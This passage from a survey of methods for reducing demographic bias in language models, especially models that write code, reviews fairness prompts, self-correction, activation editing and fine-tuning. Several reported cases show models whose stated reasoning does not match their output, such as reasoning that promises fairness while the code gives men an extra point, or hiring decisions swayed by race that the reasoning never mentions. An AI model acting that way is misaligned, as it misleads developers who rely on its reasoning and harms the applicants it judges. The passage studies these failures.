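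Adjusting the predictions generally gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than leaving them alone. In a test with open models on the adult income data, this method also did better than fair classifiers trained on the original table when there were fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, but the classifiers did better with more data. The method uses a language model to guess people's race, which some organisations would not accept, and it worked less well where those guesses were poor.

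Xian and colleagues' method requires a fixed list of possible answers, so it can't debias a model that is writing a program. But a developer who asks a closed model to write a loan classifier can read the classifier's code, change its training data and adjust its cut-offs, even though the model that wrote it is closed.

### Code that has to run

Counterfactual data augmentation sometimes produces odd English that a model can still learn from, but similar edits can break code. If a word-swapping program changes `row["husband_income"]` to `row["wife_income"]` and the data have no such column, the edited code crashes. Deleting `age` from a function's inputs causes an error wherever another part of the program still passes it in.

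Some swaps do worse damage by leaving the code in working order. This fragment uses the usual cut-offs for anaemia, in grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood:

```python
if sex == "male":
    low = 13.0
else:
    low = 12.0
anaemic = haemoglobin < low
```

Replacing "male" with "female" gives a program that runs perfectly, diagnoses anaemia in healthy women and misses it in men.

Augmentation can leave decision rules biased even when it balances which group they favour. Suppose the training code includes a function that adds a point for male applicants, and augmentation adds a copy that does the same for female applicants. A model trained on both may write programs that favour men and women equally often, but each of those programs would still discriminate.

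Breakage is easier to deal with. Programming tools can rename a variable everywhere it occurs, and running the program's tests, which isn't possible with ordinary prose, will expose many of the remaining errors. A test with known diagnoses would catch the swapped anaemia rule. Swaps can also be made more carefully. When Arzaghi and colleagues changed the gender in a person's record, they adjusted related fields so that the record still made sense.

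### What the premises count against

Equalised odds cannot be defined for a general-purpose coding model because the model has no single task, and the model cannot be "unaware of race" because attributes cannot be removed from text. Both definitions can still apply to a program the model writes. The composition results show that group fairness has to be defined and measured for the whole system.

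Evidence on intrinsic bias suggests that making a model's associations more equal may do little to make the decisions made with it fairer, which is a reason not to rely on this method. Simple word-swapping also transfers poorly because of its effect on code. Retraining is expensive, and closed weights limit who can use a method, but neither shows that a method would fail on large models.

For the older methods, the result depends on whether a developer applies them to the coding model or to the program.

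| Method | On the coding model | On a classifier in a generated program |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | No labelled outcomes or groups to weight | Usable with labelled outcomes and group data |
| Counterfactual augmentation | Usable by whoever trains the model, if the swaps respect what the code does | Usable if related fields change too |
| Adversarial training | No fixed output for the adversary to read | Usable with labelled outcomes and group data |
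| Separate thresholds | No score for each person | Usable if the law allows different cut-offs |
| Projection | Usable with access to activations, and effective in a test on a model with 27 billion parameters | Relevant only if the program uses a language model's vectors |

The methods in the right-hand column help only developers who know that their program needs debiasing and have the data to do it. Many developers will accept the first version that runs, so any protection for them has to come from the coding model, its prompt or an automatic check.

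## Telling the model to be fair

The easiest way to protect against bias is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be fair. Developers can do this with any request, even to a closed model, because it doesn't require labelled data, records of who belongs to which group, or access to the weights. A company that sells a coding tool can put the sentence in the system prompt, which is sent with every request, and this would protect developers who never think about bias. The method may also work better with newer models, since they tend to follow instructions better than older ones.

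### Moral self-correction

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) made an early case for this approach in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They tested dialogue models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained with human feedback. They asked each question in three ways: alone, with the request "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", and with that request plus a chain-of-thought about how to avoid bias.

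One test was the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In a typical question, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that it can't be determined, because the text doesn't identify either one. Larger models were more biased by default, but asking them to be fair reduced their bias, and the request combined with chain-of-thought cut the largest model's bias score by 84%. The effect appeared at 22 billion parameters and usually grew with model size and with more training on human feedback.

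In a second test, the models filled in pronouns for people in 60 occupations. Depending on the instruction, the largest models could produce pronouns that matched US employment statistics or had no relation to them. Ganguli and colleagues decline to say which is fairer.

In the third test, the researchers asked models whether a student should get into a law school course, and changed only the student's race. With the plain question, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than a white one. With the request and chain-of-thought, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student. The researchers note that such a preference may be desirable where the law allows it and the aim is to correct past injustice, but a counterfactual test would still count it as bias.

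None of these prompts defined bias. Ganguli and colleagues contrast this with the older methods, which need a precise statistical standard. Leaving out the definition is convenient, but the model then has to supply one, which may not be what the developer wanted.

Later research has qualified the result. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold of 22 billion parameters. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that models had little moral sensitivity and made poor use of outside feedback when correcting themselves. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts an earlier finding that self-correction is superficial because it barely changes the immorality detectable in a model's activations. The paper tries to explain why self-correction works anyway.

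Asking a model to revise its own answers can also make them worse. In *Self-Debias* (2026), which describes a different method from the Self-Debias that Meade and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.5 points on average when prompted to correct itself. After being trained to correct itself, the same model gained from self-correction.

The effect of reasoning alone depends heavily on the model. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) measured this effect by having models pair words with social groups, for example by choosing "Ben" or "Julia" for each word about careers or family. A score of 0 means no stereotyping and 1 means complete stereotyping. Turning reasoning on lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score only fell from 0.52 to 0.49, and Llama 3.3 70B's stayed at 0.46.

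Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, found a similar spread with the prompt "Let's think step by step". Llama 3 8B correctly declined to guess on 76% of ambiguous gender questions in one benchmark, up from 43%. On another benchmark, QwQ, a reasoning model, dropped from 85% to 68%. The paper also argues that gender bias stays in the activations, because a small network could predict from them whether the model would give a stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or "unknown" answer. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model that chose "unknown" without any underlying bias would also carry that decision in its activations.

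### Conflicting results on code

Huang and colleagues tested five prompts on the five commercial models in their study. In the basic prompt, they told the model to avoid biased code and listed the protected attributes: age, gender, region, education, occupation and race. Two others added one or two worked examples, and a fourth added "Please think step by step". In the fifth, they also told the model to consider which attributes might cause bias and then avoid using them. The table gives the percentage of programs with any bias for three of these prompts.

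| Model | No instruction | Avoid bias | Avoid bias, with two examples | Avoid bias, think step by step, avoid using the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 CodeChat | 18.0 | 31.1 | 33.8 | 33.5 |
| Claude Instant | 60.8 | 59.9 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.5 | 35.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.1 | 40.4 | 60.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4 | 59.9 | 36.2 | 68.6 | 32.3 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that prompts alone have limited effect, which is true on average, but the results varied by model. GPT-4 Turbo's bias score fell by almost two-thirds under the longest prompt, while all five prompts made CodeChat's worse. Including worked examples often made the results worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that longer prompts, which mention sensitive attributes more often, confuse the models.

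A model may also fail to detect its own bias. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the biased programs it had written, it detected 39% of those with gender bias and 19% of those with age bias. Giving the models the results of a bias test worked far better than any general instruction.

Small differences in the table mean little, because rewording the request also changes the scores. Across five paraphrases of the same request, none of which mentioned fairness, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gender bias ranged from 26% to 45%.

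Rabbi and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion, that prompts for fairness make bias worse. Their chain-of-thought prompt read "Let's think step by step. Consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness." It raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall CBS from 60.58% to 72.65% and CodeChat's from 40.06% to 55.51%. Code Llama 70B's score improved slightly, from 28.34% to 25.72%. A version that also told the model it was "a fair and impartial code developer" raised Claude 3 Haiku's score from 36.33% to 48.78%.

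The paper also gives a score for Claude 3 Haiku with chain-of-thought alone, but it should be ignored. All eight bias figures in that row are identical to the model's figures at temperature 1.0 in the temperature experiment, where the prompt had no chain-of-thought instruction. One set was presumably copied over the other.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Both studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and CodeChat, which also got worse in Huang and colleagues' tests when told to avoid bias and think step by step (from 42.5% to 49.1% and from 18.0% to 31.1%). GPT-4 improved to 40.7% under that prompt, but Rabbi and colleagues did not test it. Capability can't fully explain the difference, because Claude 3 Haiku was the best at programming of the four models Rabbi and colleagues tested and still got worse when told to be fair and impartial.

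Rabbi and colleagues' explanation is that step-by-step reasoning brings out a model's stereotypes and reinforces them. Another possibility is that the models wrote rules to help disadvantaged groups, which the test would count as bias because a CBS doesn't distinguish a rule that helps the unemployed from one that excludes them. The prompt called for fairness but didn't say that the code should ignore race or job status. A model writing a rule for scholarships or benefits might therefore favour applicants from groups it treats as disadvantaged, as Anthropic's largest model did in the admissions test. This would fit with GPT-3.5 Turbo's largest increase, which was in bias on employment status, from 33.24% to 45.60%.

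### Naming the attributes

If vague wording is the problem, a more precise instruction should work better. Bui and colleagues tested this by comparing a general instruction to avoid biased code with a specific one that banned sensitive attributes. They tried each with and without "think step by step". In a separate test on four models, they listed the banned attributes: race, sex, age, foreign, foreigners, city and region. The table shows how often programs used a sensitive attribute. The averages in the first row cover ten models, and the other averages cover nine.

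| Instruction | Conditional statements, average | Pipelines, average | Pipelines, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 88% | 89% |
| Avoid biased code | 58% | 90% | 86% |
| Avoid biased code, step by step | 48% | 82% | 67% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes | 47% | 66% | 57% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes, step by step | 41% | 58% | 46% |
| Do not use these attributes (named) | Not tested | No average given | 4% |

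The general instruction had almost no effect. Naming the attributes nearly solved the problem for Llama, and it cut their use from 79% to 3% in Qwen2.5 72B and from 71% to 9% in Gemma 3 27B. CodeGemma 7B, by far the smallest of the four, still used them 76% of the time, down from 99%. Like the GPT-4 results, this supports the idea that instructions work better on more capable models. But step-by-step reasoning did not help some models. When added to the ban on specific attributes, it raised DeepSeek Coder 33B's rate for conditional statements from 65% to 80%.

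Some of the gap between "sensitive attributes" and the named list must come from honest disagreement about what is sensitive, since few people would guess that an employee's city was on the list. But disagreement doesn't explain the whole gap. In one example, Llama had to predict crime rates under the specific ban and reason step by step. It explained that the program left out favourite colour and favourite prime number as irrelevant, but the program kept race and the number of foreigners.

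Chen and colleagues got an even clearer result from GPT-4o. One of their prompts explained what a protected attribute is, named the one being tested, and asked which attributes the task needed before requesting the function. The bias score dropped to zero for all nine combinations of dataset and attribute, including age in the income data, where it had been 99%. Their test ignores effects on fewer than about 10% of people, so some programs may still have used the attribute.

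Asking the same question without naming a protected attribute had erratic results. GPT-4o first described what the task required, then received the dataset's fields and chose among them. Sex bias fell from 78% to 36% on the income data, but race bias rose from 7% to 80% on the reoffending data.

Chen and colleagues also tried a chain-of-thought prompt in which they asked GPT-4o which attributes were necessary and which the code should avoid. On the income data, the prompt cut sex bias from 78% to 5% and marital-status bias from 93% to 8%, but age bias only from 99% to 89%. GPT-4o seems to treat age, unlike sex, as a proper basis for a decision. Education bias similarly persisted in Huang and colleagues' study. Their longest prompt cut GPT-4's gender bias from 38.6% to 0.6%, but 18.0% of its programs still had education bias, even though the prompt listed both attributes.

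Age bias did fall to 6% when Chen and colleagues combined chain-of-thought with three worked examples. The examples came from earlier programs for the same task that had passed the bias test for the same attribute, and their reasoning explained why the attribute should have little or no influence. So this is largely another way of naming the attribute, and a developer would need unbiased solutions to the task before asking the model for one.

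Giving GPT-4o web search instead of a fairness instruction reduced some biases but increased others. Marital-status bias on the income data fell from 93% to 22%, but age bias rose to 100% on both the income and the reoffending data. On the reoffending data, fewer programs had sex bias (48%, down from 74%), but those that did tended to change the outcome for more people.

A named ban is therefore the most reliable instruction in these studies, but it achieves only fairness through unawareness, so proxies remain a problem. It also requires the developer to know which attributes matter for the task. A tool company can't put a fixed list of banned attributes into its standing instructions, because some programs need them. A program that issues driving licences, for example, has to check age.

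### Reasoning without a fairness instruction

Sun and colleagues left fairness out of their main prompts, on the grounds that most real requests don't mention it. They added "Let's think step-by-step!" to the prompts for five ordinary models and compared four reasoning models with their reasoning on and off. On average, reasoning lowered the bias rate from 0.64 to 0.40. The table lists the models in order of improvement, with a code quality score (1 is best) from PyLint, which checks Python code for likely errors and poor style without running it.

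| Model | Bias rate, no reasoning | Bias rate, reasoning | Quality, no reasoning | Quality, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
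| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

(The paper's table has the two overall quality scores for Llama 3.1 8B the wrong way round, judging by the scores for its three tasks, and they are corrected here.)

Bias fell most in the four models whose code got much worse, and these four account for 87% of the total reduction. In the other five, the average bias rate fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. Across all nine models, the changes in bias and quality correlate at about 0.9.

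One explanation is that some of the programs counted as fair were incomplete or missing. A model may use up its output on reasoning and then produce only part of a function, or none, which Sun and colleagues' script would count as unbiased because it contains no scoring rule. CodeLlama's low quality score of 0.14 suggests that much of its output was not working Python.

This is an inference from published averages, and one figure in the same paper counts against it. Qwen3 14B's programs for medical treatment had a quality score of only 0.22 without reasoning, yet the script found bias in 97% of them. Poor code can evidently still contain rules that the script detects. Sun and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's focus towards demographic attributes and fairness, and away from writing correct code. To settle the question, someone would have to calculate the bias rate for complete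 functions alone.

Bui and colleagues did not check whether their programs ran, and they normally cut off each output at 512 tokens, so unfinished code could explain part of the benefit they found from step-by-step reasoning. Rabbi and colleagues leave out programs that fail to run, so unfinished code can't lower their scores. This may be one reason their results for chain-of-thought look so much worse. Code Llama is the only model family in both studies, and its bias fell in both, by under 3 percentage points in one and by 57 in the other. The studies also differed in model size, tasks and prompts.

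Other settings show the same trade-off between bias and quality. When Sun and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B reason for up to 2,048 tokens instead of 64, its bias rate fell from 0.56 to 0.35 and its quality from 0.63 to 0.46. Raising the temperature, or moving the sensitive attributes to the end of the list in the prompt, also lowered both scores. None of these changes had much effect on Qwen3 8B. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) likewise found, in tests that did not involve code, that the length of a model's reasoning predicted bias poorly.

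A later part of Sun and colleagues' study gives better evidence that instructions can reduce bias. They used two of Huang and colleagues' fairness prompts as a baseline for their own method. The chain-of-thought version cut Qwen3 14B's bias rate from 0.59 to 0.10 while its quality stayed at 0.84, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to missing code. Across five models, it lowered the average bias rate from 0.56 to 0.19, and quality fell from 0.77 to 0.69. The version with worked examples reduced bias about as much but lowered quality to 0.55. For Qwen3 14B at least, reasoning was far more effective against bias when the prompt mentioned it.

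### Fair reasoning, biased code

A developer who reads a model's chain-of-thought might take a remark about fairness as a sign that the code is safe. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge whether each piece of reasoning was biased, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators for 82% of a sample of 216. Biased reasoning usually went with biased code, but unbiased reasoning was no guarantee of fair code. In one case, a model was writing a function to score applicants for a course that trains computer teachers. It wrote "I should be cautious about bias" and added that the code should not disadvantage any group. The function contained this rule:

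```python
if applicant.gender == 'male' or \
   applicant.race in ['minority', 'underrepresented']:
    score += 1
```

The benchmark records race as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic, so the second condition, which looks like an attempt to help disadvantaged applicants, would never be true. The rule's only effect would be to give men an extra point.

Sun and colleagues built ProbeDebias, a tool that detects biased reasoning and rewrites it before the model writes the code. It doesn't change reasoning if it detects no bias, so it would probably not prevent this function.

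## Removing demographic information from a model's activations

A model that follows a fairness instruction still has information about an applicant's race and must avoid using it. Projection instead removes the information from the activations while the model runs, as iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does in small models. Of the older debiasing methods, projection has the strongest evidence that it works on large models. In tests where instructions had failed, a method derived from INLP nearly eliminated the race and gender gaps in hiring decisions by models with up to 27 billion parameters.

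### From dozens of projections to one

INLP takes many rounds because each round removes only what one classifier has found. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a single calculation is enough. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a person's group if and only if the groups have the same average vector. The "if" part is easy to see because a linear classifier's average score for a group is the score it gives to the group's average vector, so if men and women have the same average vector, they also get the same average score.

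LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes a single direction. Belrose and colleagues also used it to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, which required removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information.

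They then tested LEACE on the biographies that Ravfogel and colleagues used for INLP. The typical gap between men and women in the same profession fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 15.8 points.

This is consistent with the proof, which covers averages over everyone, not averages within a profession. Suppose one number in the vector averages 1 for both men and women, but among nurses it averages 2 for women and 0 for men. A classifier that relies on this number will recognise female nurses more often than male ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws the same distinction between erasing an attribute overall and erasing it among people with the same outcome. In group fairness terms, LEACE aims at demographic parity but can leave equalised odds violated.

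### Adapting the method to causal models

In the biography test, BERT turned each text into one vector, and LEACE edited that vector once. A causal model computes activations for every token at every layer, so information removed in one place may remain in another. Applying INLP at many layers destroys so much information that the model produces gibberish. LEACE does less damage, and Belrose and colleagues applied it to every layer of models with up to 30 billion parameters. They worked from the first layer to the last, so each edit accounted for the earlier ones.

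That experiment also concerned parts of speech, which software can label word by word. Race and gender are harder to label this way, because it is unclear whether a word like "managed" in a woman's CV should be labelled female. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, therefore label whole texts and average the activations over all their tokens. They then use affine concept editing, which moves activations to a chosen point along a direction instead of setting their component along it to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) introduced this technique in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* to control a model's behaviour.

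The procedure has four steps, which Karvonen and Marks carry out at each layer, once for race and once for gender:

1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as applicants with typically Black and typically White names, and compute the average activation for each group, r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each component by its standard deviation σ, so that components that vary a lot for other reasons count for less. Scale the result to length one. This gives the direction u.
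3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. While the model is working on a real request, shift every token's activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose the two group averages lie at +3 and −1 along u, so their midpoint is 1. If a token's activation lies at 2.6, the edit subtracts 1.6 times u, which moves it to 1 without changing anything at right angles to u. An activation at −0.5 also moves to 1, so the two applicants' activations no longer differ along u.

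Setting the value to zero would also make the applicants look alike, but zero may be far from anything the model normally computes. If the averages were 103 and 99, for example, zero would be much farther from them than the midpoint, 101. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing worked on two of their models but badly damaged Google's Gemma 3 models, possibly because those have unusually large activations.

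LEACE's proof doesn't cover this simpler edit, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments. Step 2 rescales the difference between the groups, but step 4 doesn't undo the rescaling, so the groups' averages usually end up closer together but not equal. For example, if the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, a difference of (−0.4, 0.8) remains after the edit.

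### The hiring experiment

Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used 111 real CVs, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One of the four explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

With a short job description, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. Averaged over the four instructions, gaps reached 12 points, and they always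 favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The gap disappeared when the three commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet was given the same CV under two names. It accepted "Tamika Williams", reasoning that her skills from government work would transfer, and rejected "Todd Baker", partly because of his government and military background.

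These results are a reason for caution about the instructions that worked for code. Bui et al. and Chen et al. nearly eliminated the use of sensitive attributes by telling the model which ones not to use, but their prompts were short and tidy. A real request to a coding agent may include thousands of lines of existing code and documentation, and neither study tested whether such an instruction still works with that much context.

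Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models, because editing requires access to activations. They computed the directions from unrelated artificial decisions written by a language model, then applied them to the real CVs. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The table shows the other changes. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are for prompts with realistic details.

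| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias. That can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B, because even with 12-point gaps for both race and gender, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would add only 12 points to the average. The edit must also have made this model more lenient, so an employer would have to recheck the model's standards after applying it.

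Editing the activations also reduced bias that deleting names would not remove. The researchers replaced the names on the CVs with membership of a college's alumni network, using Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, to signal Black candidates and Georgetown and Emory to signal White ones. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit shrank the gap even though its directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways. The colleges differ in more than race, but this is reasonable evidence that the models were inferring race from them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found a similar problem with anonymised CVs in Singapore. Eighteen models inferred ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies, and favoured Chinese- and Caucasian-associated men over Malay- and Indian-associated women.

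### What later studies confirm

Several studies from 2026 found the same direction of bias in hiring. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models tuned to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. Comparing ten of these models with their untuned versions showed that tuning had increased both advantages about fivefold. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models with real US job postings and found that only one favoured White-sounding names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women in five models given Japanese CVs, and an instruction to be fair again failed to remove it.

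None of these three studies repeated the editing, so the evidence that bias exists is much broader than the evidence that this method removes it. Wang and colleagues also found that the tuned models chose disabled candidates 6% less often, a bias the published edit would miss because it has directions only for race and gender. To use this method, a developer has to know which attribute to remove and have texts that differ in it. Karvonen and Marks covered only two races and two genders.

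Other work supports the view that activations hold demographic information that can affect decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft, studied mortgage decisions by open models that treated Black- and White-sounding names alike. Adding the average difference between the two groups to the activations still changed decisions, though mainly in one direction. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found a direction in the activations that tracks a model's estimate of the user's expertise. Moving activations along it changed hiring rates, and demographic details shifted activations along it even when the answers showed no difference. Information about race or gender may therefore affect the model's estimate of competence before an edit removes that information. Editing every layer from the start should limit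 this, but editing a single late layer would not.

### When one direction is not enough

An earlier attempt had shown that edits can fail when the prompt changes. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used pairs of invented applicants to search for a group of directions that carried an applicant's race in two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Copying that part of one applicant's activations into another's should change the decision just as swapping their names would. In Gemma, they used 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at one layer.

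The bias score ranges from 0 to 50 and measures how much the decision about one set of qualifications varied across names suggesting four races. Replacing the part of each activation that represents race with its average cut Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 for college admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. Fairness instructions were less effective. "Do not discriminate" raised the hiring score to 20.3, and several other instructions led Gemma to reject everybody.

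The directions found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions data as a bulleted list, the edit cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced bias only about as well as replacing the whole layer with an average. Transfer was even weaker in Llama.

Karvonen and Marks computed their directions from artificial texts partly to test this weakness, and their edit still worked on very different prompts. They used larger models and one direction per attribute instead of hundreds, and they edited every layer and token instead of one, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) also reports good transfer for a related method, which steers a model away from bias by adding a fixed vector to its activations. In its tests, vectors computed from one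 dataset worked on other tasks and models.

Results from medicine are less encouraging. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on mentions of Black patients, but also on mentions of cocaine use and incarceration. When asked to invent a patient who abused cocaine, the model made the patient Black 88% of the time. Switching the feature off cut this to 46%, while an instruction cut it only to 64%.

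The ranking reversed on more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes. Switching off all the features related to race had no effect in three of five tests and a marginal effect in the other two, while an instruction significantly reduced bias in four. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks race may be spread across many features and mixed up with medical concepts. They edited individual features, mostly at one layer, so the result does not directly contradict the hiring experiment. But success on a simple task is weak evidence that a method will work on a complicated one, such as writing a program.

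### Writing code with an edited model

All these experiments tested decisions or text. No published study seems to have measured whether editing activations reduces bias in generated code, and there is reason to doubt that the hiring results would carry over to code.

When a model screens a CV, the applicant's name shifts its activations towards one demographic group. A coding prompt usually describes no person, only a field called `gender`. Removing the difference between men and women from the activations might make a rule such as `if gender == "male": score += 1` less likely, because the model would have less basis for favouring one value. But a pipeline that lists `["income", "age", "gender"]` as inputs favours neither value, so the edit could leave it unchanged. Bui and colleagues found that sensitive attributes were used most often in pipelines.

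Preventing a model from writing code that uses a sensitive field would probably require removing a different direction from its activations, one computed from programs that use the field and programs that ignore it. Both sets of programs would have to come from the same prompts. Otherwise the direction might only reflect whether the word "gender" appears in the prompt, and removing it could stop the model from detecting the field when it should.

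Many programs have to store, check or report gender. An edited model could probably still write most of them, because the edit removes variation along only one direction among thousands, and the words "male" and "female" differ along many others. Karvonen and Marks aim to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions without necessarily erasing the concepts. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) offers some evidence that this is possible. In its tests, one way of removing gender-related features reduced bias by 6.1% and raised accuracy by 0.8%. Other edits had side effects. One way of removing race features reduced the model's accuracy on names by 14.5%, and another edit reduced gender and race bias by less than 10% each but increased bias about education by 75.5%.

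Erasing gender is riskier for programs that must treat men and women differently. To write the anaemia test described earlier, a model has to match each cut-off to the right sex. If part of that connection lies along the erased direction, the model might swap the cut-offs or use one for everybody. The part-of-speech experiment shows how much damage erasing a needed concept can do. It raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. Gender matters to far fewer words than grammar does, so erasing it should do much less damage overall, but a general test like MMLU could miss that damage for the same reason.

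Researchers could test the edit directly by giving an edited and an unedited model the same programming tasks, including some where sex is irrelevant and others, like anaemia screening, where the right answer depends on it. They would then count wrong results as well as biased ones. If the edit reduced bias but caused errors in the medical programs, the operator could switch it off for those requests, because the edit leaves the model's weights unchanged. The operator would first have to recognise which requests need sex as an input.

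## Retraining, editing weights and steering word choice

A company that owns a coding model can train the whole model further or edit a small set of its weights, so that every user gets less biased code without asking for it. A cheaper option is to leave the weights alone and adjust which words the model chooses as it writes. Almost all the evidence on these methods comes from ordinary text, and the one experiment on coding models had a questionable target.

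### Training on examples and preferences

**Supervised fine-tuning** works like instruction tuning, with answers chosen to counter stereotypes. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work, followed by a continuation that describes her as a young woman. Training uses only the good continuation, so the model has to infer what to avoid.

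**Direct preference optimisation** (DPO) also uses a bad answer, such as a continuation that makes the physicist an older white man. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and measures how far the model has moved from that copy on each answer. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, give the quantity that training minimises, averaged over all the pairs:

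−log σ( β [ log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is that under the frozen copy, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, the value Paraschou and colleagues used, doubling the probability of the good answer and halving that of the bad one lowers the loss to 0.626.

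**Safety-oriented reinforcement learning** has more parts. Xu and colleagues tested a version called Safe RLHF, which first trains two scoring models on human preferences, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The language model then writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well on helpfulness without scoring badly on harm. *BiasGRPO* (2026) argues that DPO and the usual reinforcement learning algorithm both have major drawbacks for reducing bias. It proposes having the model write several answers to each prompt and training it to favour those that score above the group's average.

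Larger models need more memory to train. Ordinary fine-tuning typically uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store its value, its gradient and some running averages. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 130 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion needs over a terabyte. Training a small set of added parameters instead saves most of this memory. Xu and colleagues used this method to run supervised fine-tuning and DPO on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with two 48-gigabyte graphics cards. Safe RLHF used eight 80-gigabyte cards.

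### Subtracting a bias

Developers can use task vectors to make a model fairer. They train a copy of the model to give stereotyped answers, then subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference is the task vector, which they subtract from the original weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.53 in the biased copy, the edited model's weight is 0.47.

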